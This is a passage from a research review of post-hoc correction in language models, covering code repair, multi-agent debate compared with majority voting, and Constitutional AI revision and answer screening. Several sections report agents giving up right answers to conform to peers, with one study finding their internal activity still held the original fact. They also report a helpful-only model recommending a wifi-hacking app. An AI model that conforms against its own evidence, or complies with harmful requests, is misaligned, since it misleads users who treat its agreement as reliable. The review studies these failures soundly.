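Newer models seem to make better use of repair in programming. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, published in April, compared one program and up to four repairs with five independent programs. The problems were the 164 tasks in HumanEval:

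| Model | Solved with repair | Tokens | Solved with fresh attempts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 |

In 2023, repeatedly repairing a few programs was often worse than sampling new ones. Here, repairing a single program was at least as good for the three larger models, but it led by only four problems for Llama 3.3 70B and six for Scout. The comparison is also limited because HumanEval is easy for current models and the two strategies used different temperatures.

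The token savings are less convincing. Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, but resampling apparently drew all five programs for every problem, judging by the token totals. If resampling had also stopped at the first success, it would probably have used about 75,000 tokens with Llama 3.3 70B, fewer than repair used.

Arimbur also reports that repair improved the scores of all seven models in the wider study, including two versions of Gemini 2.5, though it couldn't have lowered them because the system revised only failing programs. More usefully, Arimbur reports that the models repaired about 77% of errors caused by undefined names but only 45% of those in which the program ran and gave a wrong output. The error message includes the undefined name, and a wrong output can have many causes.

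Both programming studies scored repairs with the same tests that guided them, so when the tests are incomplete, some of the programs that pass will probably be wrong. The planning results cover only GPT-4. The strongest models of 2026 might gain more than GPT-4 did from detailed feedback on plans, given how well they used exact feedback on text.

Generating more answers can't help when the model hasn't learned the correct one. Polat and colleagues compared gated correction with generating eight answers and choosing the best. For formation energies, which the models had often learned but stated inconsistently, choosing among eight answers gave an error rate of 21%, against 24% for gated correction. For molecular formulas, gated correction had the lower error rate, because the database could supply formulas that the model had never learned. Gated correction needed about 1.75 times as many model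 calls as a single answer, while choosing among eight answers needed eight times as many.

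## How does multi-agent debate work?

In multi-agent debate, a model gets feedback from other attempts at the same question, so debate needs no tests, database or trained critic. In the basic method, each agent is a separate conversation with the same model.

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, developed one of the first versions:

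1. Each of N agents answers the question without seeing the others.
2. Each agent receives the other agents' full answers, including their reasoning, and answers again with these as additional information.
3. Step 2 repeats with the latest answers until the agents have revised T times.
4. If the agents still disagree, the most frequent of their last answers becomes the result.

The agents write N first answers and N more in each revision round, so a debate takes N(T + 1) calls to the model. Three agents make six calls with one revision round and nine with two. (Du and colleagues count the first answers as a round, so their "two rounds" contain one revision.)

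Counting calls underestimates the compute that debate needs, because the prompts get longer. In the code that Du and colleagues released, each agent keeps its whole conversation, so in revision round t it reads t answers from each of the N agents, including itself. Over T revision rounds, the agents together read N²T(T + 1)/2 answers, which is 9 for three agents and one round, 27 for three agents and two rounds, and 36 for six agents and one round.

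### Who persuades whom

Suppose three agents attempt the pencil problem. Agents A and B get 168 for the product and give the right answer, 118, while C gets 158 and answers 108. In the revision round, C reads two solutions with a product of 168, repeats the multiplication and changes its answer to 118. But if B had made the same mistake as C, A would have read two solutions with a product of 158 and might have changed its right answer to 108.

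In both cases, a vote on the first answers would have given the same result as the debate. A revision round affects the result only if it breaks a tie or moves agents away from the most frequent first answer.

Real transcripts contain both kinds of persuasion. Du and colleagues asked two copies of ChatGPT to count the pieces of laundry from 80 hotel rooms. Each room had two sheets, one comforter, twice as many pillowcases as sheets and twice as many towels as pillowcases. One agent correctly counted 2 + 1 + 4 + 8 = 15 pieces per room, or 1,200 in total. The other counted only two pillowcases and four towels per room, which gave 720. After reading the first agent's solution, the second agent corrected both numbers and answered 1,200.

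In another debate, an agent abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. The agents had to find the true size of an audience, given that a woman's report of 48 people overstated it by 20%. One agent correctly solved 1.2x = 48 and got 40. The other took 20% off 48 and got 38.4. In the next round, the first agent called the other's answer incorrect, but then calculated 48 × 0.8 = 38.4 itself. Both agents ended at 38, after rounding off the fraction that might have alerted them to the mistake.

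Debate can also lead agents to the right answer when no answer has a majority. Three agents had to find the sum of six positive integers written on the faces of a cube. Each corner was labelled with the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there, and these products added up to 1,001. The agents first answered 18, 1,001 and 31. The right answer is 31, because the sums of the three pairs of opposite faces multiply to 1,001, which is 7 × 11 × 13, and 7 + 11 + 13 = 31. After one round of revision, all three agents answered 31.

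### The two hopes behind the method

Debate relies partly on the assumption that different instances make different errors. Majority voting relies on this too, since scattered wrong answers rarely outnumber the right one. Debate also assumes that sound arguments persuade more often than unsound ones. Voting doesn't need this assumption because it counts only the answers, not the reasoning behind them.

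Exchanging answers achieves little unless agents tend to favor right answers over wrong ones. Suppose each agent copied the answer of another agent chosen at random. If k of the N agents are right, the expected number of right agents that copy a wrong answer is k(N − k)/(N − 1). The expected number of wrong agents that copy a right answer is the same, so average accuracy would not change. If the agents all copied the majority instead, the debate would give the same answer as a majority vote.

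In the conference version of their paper, Du and colleagues (2024) tested what the arguments contribute by letting agents see only one another's final answers. When the agents also saw the reasoning, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 81.8% on arithmetic, from 81.6% to 85.0% on GSM8K, and from 63.0% to 71.1% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. This fits the second hope, although each test used only about 100 questions.

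Agents that exchange reasoning can also reach an answer that none of them gave at first, which voting cannot do. In one problem, a 200 GB file downloads at 2 GB per minute, stops at 40% for a 20-minute restart, and then downloads again from the beginning. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes, with a solution that included the 40 minutes before the interruption. Google's Bard answered 100 minutes, and its solution included the 100 minutes that the whole file takes. After the exchange, ChatGPT revised its answer to 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes, which is correct. Such cases don't prove that the exchange caused the improvement, because revising also gives each agent another attempt.

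### The original results

Du and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5 from March 2023, with three agents and one revision round. The table gives percentages from the 2024 version:

| Task | Questions | One answer | Self-correction | Vote among six | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with six numbers | 100 | 67.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K | 100 | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| MMLU | 100 | 63.9 | 57.7 | 67.0 | 71.1 |
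| Naming a legal chess move | 100 | 29.3 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 45.2 |

The agents also chose moves in 300 chess games, and a chess program scored the moves. Debate averaged 122.9, compared with 105.2 for the vote and 91.4 for one answer. In another task, the agents wrote biographies of computer scientists, which ChatGPT checked against known facts. The share of facts that matched rose from 66.0% with one answer to 73.8% with debate. This task had no vote, because voting relies on counting identical answers, which doesn't work for free-form biographies.

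The vote used six answers to match the six calls in a debate. This is a fairer baseline than the one in the 2023 version, where the vote scored only 69.0% on arithmetic. The two methods also generated similar amounts of text. On GSM8K, the vote produced 660 tokens per question and the debate 524, but the agents in the debate had more input to process.

Each task had only 100 questions, so debate's leads over the vote on GSM8K and MMLU could each be due to chance. This is less likely for GSM8K, because after two more samples of 100 problems, debate had solved 250 of 300 and the vote 233. GPT-4 also did better with debate than with the vote, scoring 88% versus 84% on MMLU and 56% versus 45% on MATH. Later studies dispute whether debate has a general advantage over voting.

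Agreement at the end of a debate is weak evidence that the answer is right. On GSM8K, the agents reached a consensus about 89% of the time, and Du and colleagues note that the agents would confidently affirm a shared wrong answer. Prompts that encouraged agents to keep their own solutions led to slower agreement but better final answers.

### Opponents, judges and examiners

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol et al., 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no accepted definition of multi-agent debate. In most designs, as in the one above, every agent reads every other agent's answer word for word, and a vote decides the result. The review attributes the prevalence of this design to convention rather than systematic comparison.

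Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, gave the agents opposite roles instead. One agent answers the question, and the other is prompted to disagree and give its own answer. After each round, a third instance, the judge, decides whether the debate has produced a solution. If there is still no solution after three rounds, the judge picks an answer from the transcript.

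One of their questions asks how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. Dividing the circumferences gives 3, but the trip around the larger circle adds a turn, so the answer is 4. GPT-3.5 answered 3 and kept that answer when it reviewed its own work. In the debate, the opposing agent pointed out the extra turn.

On 200 questions with tempting wrong answers like this one, debate raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 26.0% to 37.0%, while a vote reached 29.5%. But when Du and colleagues compared this design with their own, it scored 61.0% on GSM8K, well below the 77.0% for a single answer. Telling debaters to disagree probably helps when the first answer is usually wrong and hurts when it is usually right.

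The judge can also be biased. When GPT-4 judged debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 200 translations, it chose GPT-4's side 136 times when GPT-4 spoke second and 120 times when it spoke first. Liang and colleagues conclude that a judge favors its own model. But GPT-4 was also the stronger model, so it may have won some of these debates because its translations were better.

Multi-agent debate is a way for models to improve an answer, and any judge it uses is usually another language model. It is separate from the research on oversight that Irving, Christiano and Amodei began in 2018, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, such as a person, to help the judge assess claims it would struggle to check alone.

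In cross-examination, models ask and answer questions instead of exchanging solutions. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), an examiner questions a model about a claim it made, for up to five turns, looking for contradictions. The examiner can be the same model with a different prompt. In one example, the claim was that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. Under questioning, the model named Hymenaeus as the god of marriage and Hera as the goddess, and the examiner ruled the claim incorrect.

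Across several sets of factual questions, the method caught more than 70% of false claims, and more than 80% of the claims it rejected were false. It ends with a verdict and does not rewrite the answer, so it supplies a critic but no refiner. It is less likely to catch an error that the model repeats consistently.

### Different models and stated confidence

Copies of one model are likely to share some errors, so another variant uses different models. Du and colleagues tested this with Bard and ChatGPT on 20 GSM8K problems. Bard solved 11 alone, ChatGPT solved 14 alone, and the two together solved 17. The result is promising, but the test was very small.

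*ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) combines ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2. Each model gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1, then reads the other models' responses before revising its own. The discussion stops when all three agree or after a fixed number of rounds, so a question takes three, six or nine calls. The final answer is the one with the highest total confidence. If two models answer 108 with a confidence of 0.4 each and one answers 118 with a confidence of 0.9, then 118 wins by 0.9 to 0.8, although a majority vote would choose 108.

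Weighting votes by confidence helps only if agents are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Du and colleagues found that agents reported high confidence even when they disagreed about a fact. *ReConcile* therefore rescales the agents' stated confidence before using it as a weight, but reports that an unweighted vote worked nearly as well.

On a test of date problems, *ReConcile* beat the best earlier debate method by 11.4%. The earlier methods used only copies of ChatGPT, while *ReConcile* combined ChatGPT with two other models, whose abilities may explain part of the lead. On most tasks, *ReConcile*'s prompts included human explanations that had corrected a model's mistakes on other questions. The prompts for the date problems had none, so the lead there did not depend on them.

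### Agents that see only some of the others

Having each agent read fewer answers is the most direct way to reduce the compute a debate uses. In *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, Li, Du and colleagues (2024) arranged six agents in a ring. Each agent read only its own answer and those of its two neighbors, so it read three answers per round instead of six.

With GPT-3.5 and 100 questions per test, the ring used 41.5% less input on a set of algebra problems and 43.6% less on GSM8K than an arrangement in which every agent read all the others. Accuracy on the algebra problems was 66.0% with the ring and 64.0% with the full arrangement, and accuracy on GSM8K was 84.5% with both. Intermediate numbers of connections gave slightly higher or lower scores with no clear trend, so the reduction in input is much better established than any gain in accuracy.

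A ring also slows the spread of an answer, right or wrong. An answer needs three revision rounds to reach the agent on the opposite side, while in a fully connected debate every agent reads it in the first round. The delay gives the agents more time to develop different solutions, but a short debate may end before a good argument has reached every agent.

Newer systems choose the connections between agents during the debate. In *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026), agents send compressed feedback over selected links and give more weight to agents they have reason to trust. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) questions whether such systems are worth the added complexity and proposes a simpler one in which each agent reads the output of randomly chosen peers.

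## Does debate do better than a vote?

Debate usually does no better than a majority vote over the same number of answers, and it takes more compute because the agents read one another's solutions. Debate has beaten voting in some tests, but mostly by small margins or with additions such as confidence scores and message filters. Nearly all of the evidence comes from tests on GPT-3.5 and small open models.

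### Tests at equal cost

In 2023, Huang and colleagues repeated the GSM8K experiment of Du and colleagues. They used the same prompts and the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but tested all 1,319 problems instead of 100. Three agents answered and then revised twice, so a full debate produced nine answers. These are the percentages solved:

| Answers used | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7 | – |
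| 3 | 82.5 | – |
| 6 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| 9 | 88.2 | 83.0 |

When each method used nine answers, the vote solved about 69 more problems than the debate. The second round of revision took more computation but did not improve accuracy.

The two papers report nearly the same accuracy for debate but different accuracy for voting. Du and colleagues' debates solved 250 of 300 problems (83.3%), compared with 83.2% in the re-test. Their vote among six solved only 233 (77.7%), compared with 85.3% in the re-test. The cause of this difference is unclear, but debate's apparent advantage in the original paper depended on the vote's low score.

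Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared the two methods on seven benchmarks with five agents. Their vote counted only the agents' first answers, before any exchange, so it was much cheaper than a debate. They tried nine forms of debate, which differed in the number of rounds and in who read whose answers. The table shows average accuracy:

| Model | One agent | Best form of debate | Vote among five |
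|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, the gap comes entirely from the arithmetic benchmark, where the vote scored 99% and this form of debate scored 76%. Without arithmetic, the vote averages 73.2% and debate 73.4%. For Llama, the vote still leads by about two points when arithmetic is excluded. With the larger Qwen2.5 32B, the vote and the best debate were practically equal on the two benchmarks tested.

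Debate beat the vote in some cases. On exam questions in professional medicine, all nine forms of debate did better than the vote with Qwen, scoring 80.5% to 81.6% against 79.4%. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen's best debate scored 85.7% and its vote 83.0%. These leads are small (six questions out of 272 in medicine), and the best of nine scores is probably partly due to chance. With Llama, the vote won on both benchmarks. Giving the Qwen agents roles such as doctor and psychologist raised the best debate score in medicine to 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for a vote among agents with the same roles. When the agents had roles on GSM8K, however, the vote scored 93.7% and debate 89.0%.

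A much broader test came in September 2026. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, used 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Three agents answered and revised twice, and the comparison was a vote among nine answers from the same model. Each task had 100 questions:

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
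| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate and the vote both clearly improved on a single answer where there was room to improve. The only statistically significant difference between them was on CommonsenseQA, where the vote did better. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total.

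Comparing debate and voting at the same number of answers therefore favors debate. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) matched total tokens instead. A debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, with two rounds of revision, used about as many tokens as 22 separate answers. On 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, debate scored 56.7%. The vote it was compared with scored 58.1%, using 16 answers and fewer tokens than the debate. The difference could be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval rules out an advantage for debate of more than 3.5 points.

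*PACE* also re-examined nine published studies of multi-agent systems. On average, these systems scored 4.2 points lower than baselines that sampled several answers or had a matched budget. The average includes designs other than debate, and six of the nine studies were skeptical audits, so it does not represent the whole literature.

### Why exchanging answers may not help

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which agents count answers. Each agent has a positive number for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities. To answer a question, the agent draws a set of probabilities from this distribution and uses them to draw an answer. In each revision round, it raises an answer's number by 1 for every agent that gave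 that answer, including itself.

Suppose there are two possible answers, and each of five agents starts with a count of 3 for the right one and 2 for the wrong one. Each agent's belief in the right answer is 3/5, or 0.60. If c of the five first answers are right, the belief after one round is

(3 + c)/(5 + 5)

The agent's updated belief in the right answer can be anything from 0.3, if none of the five answers it reads is right, to 0.8, if all are. On average three of the five are right, so the expected belief is still 0.60. A process whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale. By the theorem, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale if it equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. Individual debates can move toward the right answer or away from it, but the two effects cancel on average.

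A vote takes advantage of the same small lead. If five independent answers are each right with probability 0.60, the chance that at least three are right is

0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² ≈ 0.683

A debate also ends with a vote, so comparing 0.683 with 0.60 understates its accuracy. In this example, a vote after one round of revision is right with probability 0.667, slightly below the 0.683 for a vote on the first answers. The accuracy drops because all the agents have updated on the same five answers, which makes them more likely to be wrong together. The model therefore predicts that debate keeps most of the benefit of voting but takes more computation and loses a little accuracy.

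The paper also proves that the vote's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of agents grows, provided that the right answer is the most likely one, even if its probability is below 50%. The simplest form of the guarantee needs more than K/Δ² agents, where K is the number of possible answers and Δ is the right answer's lead in probability over the next most likely. In the example, that means more than 2/0.2² = 50 agents, so this form doesn't cover a typical debate among three or five. The paper gives a separate result for small groups.

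### Do the arguments count?

In the model, an agent counts its peers' answers and ignores their reasoning, so a sound solution has no more influence than a bad one. Choi and colleagues support the theorem with evidence that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round.

Ferreira and colleagues found that agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. Under the counting model, the two shares should be about equal. In a separate test of ten teams that mixed different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed level through the fifth round. Some of this gain may come from having a second attempt.

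Two experiments tested whether the content of the messages matters. Du and colleagues' GPT-3.5 agents gained three to eight points when they could read one another's reasoning. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced every peer message with one about a different question, cut or repeated to match the original's length. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.0% with these irrelevant messages and 56.7% with real ones, a difference of about four questions out of 250. The arguments seem to have helped GPT-3.5 more than Llama, but the tasks also differed.

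In most debates, every agent receives the same question, so a message can't give its reader new information about the answer. It can only save the reader some thinking. The theoretical case for debate is stronger when the agents start with different information, and *PACE* tested this by having five agents choose among four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favored the wrong candidate. Each also saw two of six further criteria that favored the right one.

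Debate scored 18.2%, while a vote that used nearly the same number of tokens scored 1.0%. Both did worse than guessing, which would score 25%. A single call with all the criteria in the prompt scored 92.5%. The agents mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6% of cases.

### Giving up a right answer to agree

Agents often adopt the majority's answer. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) measured this in plain debates between copies of Qwen3 8B. On GSM8K, agents in the minority gave up a right answer for the majority's wrong one 43.3% of the time, and a wrong answer for the majority's right one 65.2% of the time, so majorities were only somewhat more persuasive when they were right. Accuracy was still 93.5%, which suggests that wrong majorities were rare. The paper's method, which regulates how agents influence one another, cut the rate of switching to a wrong answer to 12.5% and raised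 the rate of switching to a right one to 84.2%, but accuracy rose only to 94.0%.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that agents adopted the most common answer among their peers up to 85.5% of the time. The teams often produced a right answer and then discarded it. Choosing the right answer whenever a team had produced one would have raised accuracy by up to 32.3 percentage points.

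An agent may change its answer without being persuaded. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studied this in a controlled experiment with four models and some preregistered tests. Each agent completed a statement alone, then saw its peers unanimously give a different answer. Completing the statement required an intermediate fact, such as which country the Sagrada Familia is in. In three of the four models, the internal activity of agents that switched to their peers' answer still represented the fact behind their original one.

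Whether an agent could see its own earlier answer also mattered. When the researchers hid that answer, Qwen3.5 4B gave in in 89% of cases, up from 8%. A debate that shows agents only their peers' messages could therefore make some models much more likely to conform.

An agent that changes its answer may be responding reasonably to an argument rather than conforming. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) tries to separate persuasion from conformity by showing GPT-4o either a peer's answer alone or a plausible but wrong argument for that answer. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because hiding how many peers agree might reduce conformity but would not protect an agent from a persuasive mistake.

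Conformity also hides disagreement that can warn users of a wrong answer. In the MMLU-Pro test, the five Llama agents agreed unanimously on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions after debate, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) also found that debate increased unanimous errors and brought limited gains in accuracy. A user who treats agreement as a sign of reliability would be misled more often after a debate than after a vote.

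### Giving right answers more influence

The theorem suggests that debate needs some way to give right answers more influence than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues first tested the ideal case. The software checked each agent's answer against the known correct answer and, if it was right, kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds from about 71% to 83%.

They then replaced the label, which real users don't have, with the majority's answer. In one version, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. In the other, an agent adopts the majority's answer with 30% probability and otherwise answers again. After five rounds, these versions averaged 75.2% and 75.8%. They did better than plain debate by making it behave more like a vote, but still fell short of the original vote's 76.9%.

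*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) tried to improve both the starting answers and the way agents weigh them. For the starting answers, the software samples ten and picks five that include as many different answers as possible. This raises the chance that at least one agent starts with the right answer, from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5 7B. But picking for variety also discards repeated answers, which a vote uses as evidence.

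In the second method, each agent states its confidence from 0 to 10, and the others take it into account. The researchers prove that if more confident answers are right more often, the expected belief in the right answer rises. In the earlier example, if a right answer adds 0.8 to the count and a wrong one adds 0.6, the expected belief after one round is about 0.63 instead of 0.60.

These are average accuracies over the six benchmarks, calculated from the paper's results:

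| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among five | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Plain debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate with varied first answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate with both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Both additions beat the vote on average, but the comparison favors them. A debate with varied first answers produces 30 answers, compared with five for the vote. The confidence method uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to state its confidence accurately and to use other agents' confidence. This training changes the model's parameters, so the method goes beyond post-hoc correction. A fairer baseline for this method would be a vote among answers from the trained model.

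*Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, March 2026) changes which messages the agents read, without any training. After each round, another call to a language model selects the answers that differ most from one another and from the majority, and passes them on word for word. If two agents answer A and one answers B, the two that chose A see only the argument for B. The prompt also includes the last vote and a measure of how uncertain the model was about each answer.

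The reason for filtering is that similar answers add little information. If N answers have equal variance and a correlation of ρ between each pair, together they are worth only

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five answers are worth about 1.7. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was:

| Model | Vote | Plain debate | Filtered debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.9% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
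| Qwen2.5 3B | 61.4% | 54.3% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3 7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 68.9% | 71.1% |

Filtered debate beat the vote with all four models, by 1.1 to 5.9 points. This is some of the best evidence for debate without training. Plain debate also beat the vote with the smallest model, mainly because of GSM8K, where debate scored 63.0% and the vote scored 49.4%. A model this weak may gain more from reading a worked solution than from making another attempt.

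### Teams of different models

Another way to improve debate is to mix different models. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) criticizes debate in general but recommends this version. Debates that mixed GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B scored 6.4% higher than the average of debates using each model alone. Beating that average doesn't show that mixing is better than using only the better model, which a user could choose instead. The comparison also didn't include a vote between the two models.

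*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that teams that mixed different models of 7 to 8 billion parameters only occasionally beat the best single-model team. That comparison did not include a vote. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote among nine answers from the same models. Debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4%. Debate won in only 83 of 320 comparisons, although many of the others were ties.

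Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. Some weak teams also beat their best member by 10 points or more on knowledge questions, but a vote among the same models gained even more. Debate's only significant win was on MMLU, where teams of five agents (four models, with the weakest used twice) beat a vote among 15 answers by 2.8 points. Mixing models is therefore useful, but a vote provides most of the benefit.

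### When to debate and when to trust the minority

Even if debate and voting are equally accurate on average, they may succeed on different questions. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested in May whether a system could choose between them in advance. Each method could generate up to 960 tokens per question. Debate used two agents and a moderator, and the vote used three answers. MuSiQue is a set of questions that require several facts:

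| Benchmark and model | One answer | Vote | Debate | Any of the three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% | 57.7% |
| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% | 90.7% |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% | 95.3% |

On MuSiQue, choosing the best method for each question would score about 14 points higher than the best single method. Some of that gain is luck, since any three attempts will succeed on partly different questions. The token budgets were also less equal than they look. Debate used a median of more than 400 tokens on MuSiQue, while the vote used at most 117.

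The best simple rule was to debate only when the three answers in the vote all differed. It gained 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral over the best single method, though both gains could be due to chance. For Llama, debate on these three-way splits corrected 16 wrong answers and spoiled two right ones. When the vote was unanimous, debate corrected 17 wrong answers but spoiled 18 right ones. Debate is therefore unlikely to do harm when the answers all differ, but the rule skips many questions where debate would help.

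According to the paper's abstract, the vote was unanimous and wrong in 66% of the cases where debate helped. But in the paper's counts for Llama, this was true of only 17 out of 47 cases, or 36%. The share reaches 66% only if two-to-one splits are included.

A system can also keep the vote but overrule it when the minority seems to be right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with debates between GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. After two rounds of revision, the models still disagreed two to one on 686 of 1,754 questions, and the minority was right in 175 of these cases (25.5%). The share ranged from 14% on pronoun questions to 47% on CommonsenseQA. Always siding with the minority would therefore greatly reduce accuracy, but doing so only when it is right could add 10 percentage points across all the questions.

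GPT-4o could not reliably tell when the majority was wrong. After reading the debates, it overturned 70 wrong majority answers but also 94 right ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. A small statistical classifier made 39 right changes and 9 wrong ones, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points. It used 22 features of each debate, such as how often agents endorsed the minority's reasoning and whether the minority held its position.

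This classifier must be trained on questions with known answers. The researchers also chose a separate decision threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they scored, which probably inflated the result. With one threshold for all benchmarks, the gain was 1.1 points.

A system can identify a correct minority answer without a debate. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) sampled 128 answers per question from Qwen3 1.7B and divided them into 16 groups. Groups whose answers disagreed internally passed part of their vote to groups with similar reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, this raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2% without training, labels or any exchange between agents. The whole gain came from how much of its vote each group kept, so agreement among repeated answers can serve as a measure of confidence.

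### Reasoning and frontier models

Reasoning models write so much that a debate between them can outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. This happened in some of the debates run by Ferreira and colleagues, and the models returned empty answers, which the software scored as wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate at first trailed the vote by 1.8 points, but the gap shrank to 0.1 points after the researchers repeated the affected runs with a larger window. Other negative results for debate with reasoning models may have the same cause.

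The amount of reasoning also affects the comparison. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared multi-agent systems with a single agent given the same number of reasoning tokens. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, the multi-agent systems led by 7.7 points at 100 tokens but trailed by 1.2 to 3.5 points at 500 or more. These figures include designs other than debate, and half of the 96 comparisons that the audit took from the study tested one that refines a single answer step by step in one conversation. Excluding those comparisons moves the average difference from −0.7 to +0.2 points, so the study provides little evidence of a general advantage for either side. Using several agents may help mainly when a single agent has too few tokens to finish its reasoning.

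No published study appears to have tested debate against a vote using the same amount of compute on the frontier models of 2026. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) includes GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but as judges of a debate, not as debaters whose answers could be compared with a vote. Results from small models may not carry over, since stronger models might be better at telling sound arguments from bad ones. Stronger models also make fewer errors on standard benchmarks, so a useful test would need problems hard enough that their answers still differ. Zhu and colleagues found that first answers varied more on harder benchmarks and that debate tended to help more there, though the link between variety and gain was very weak for individual questions.

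## Can post-hoc correction remove harmful or biased content?

Post-hoc correction can remove a lot of harmful content, particularly when the harm is plain from the answer's wording. It is less reliable for stereotypes, and it can make models refuse harmless requests or drop useful content. Telling the model what to avoid before it answers provides part of the same benefit with less computation. Most of the tests used small or older models.

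### Revising an answer by a written principle

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a model criticize its own answers according to a list of written principles, which they called a constitution. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. Each round works as follows:

1. The software draws one of 16 principles at random. Each principle consists of a request for criticism and a matching request for revision.
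2. The model criticizes its latest answer as the principle asks.
3. The model rewrites the answer in the light of that criticism.

In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it. When asked how its answer is harmful or illegal, the model replies that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy. Its revised answer advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble.

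The researchers ran four rounds of revision per request. After reading samples, they judged that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, while the benefit of later ones was less clear. They scored the answers with separate models trained on human preferences. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision and helpfulness scores fell. The researchers warn that high scores are less trustworthy, so the later gains are uncertain.

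Writing a critique first helped mainly small models. Large models did almost as well when they skipped the critique and rewrote the answer directly. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers. The request to remove harmful content probably accounted for much of this improvement by itself.

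Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on the revised answers, which goes beyond post-hoc correction. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) applied the full training method to Llama 3 8B, which improved harmlessness by 40% but reduced helpfulness by 9%. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to draft, criticize and revise within a single response, using whatever principles the user supplies.

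### Screening finished answers

A system can also withhold a harmful answer instead of rewriting it. Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Self Defense*, showed finished answers to a second instance of a model and asked whether they were harmful. They tested 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models:

| Model that screens | Model that answered | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged |
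|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 0% |
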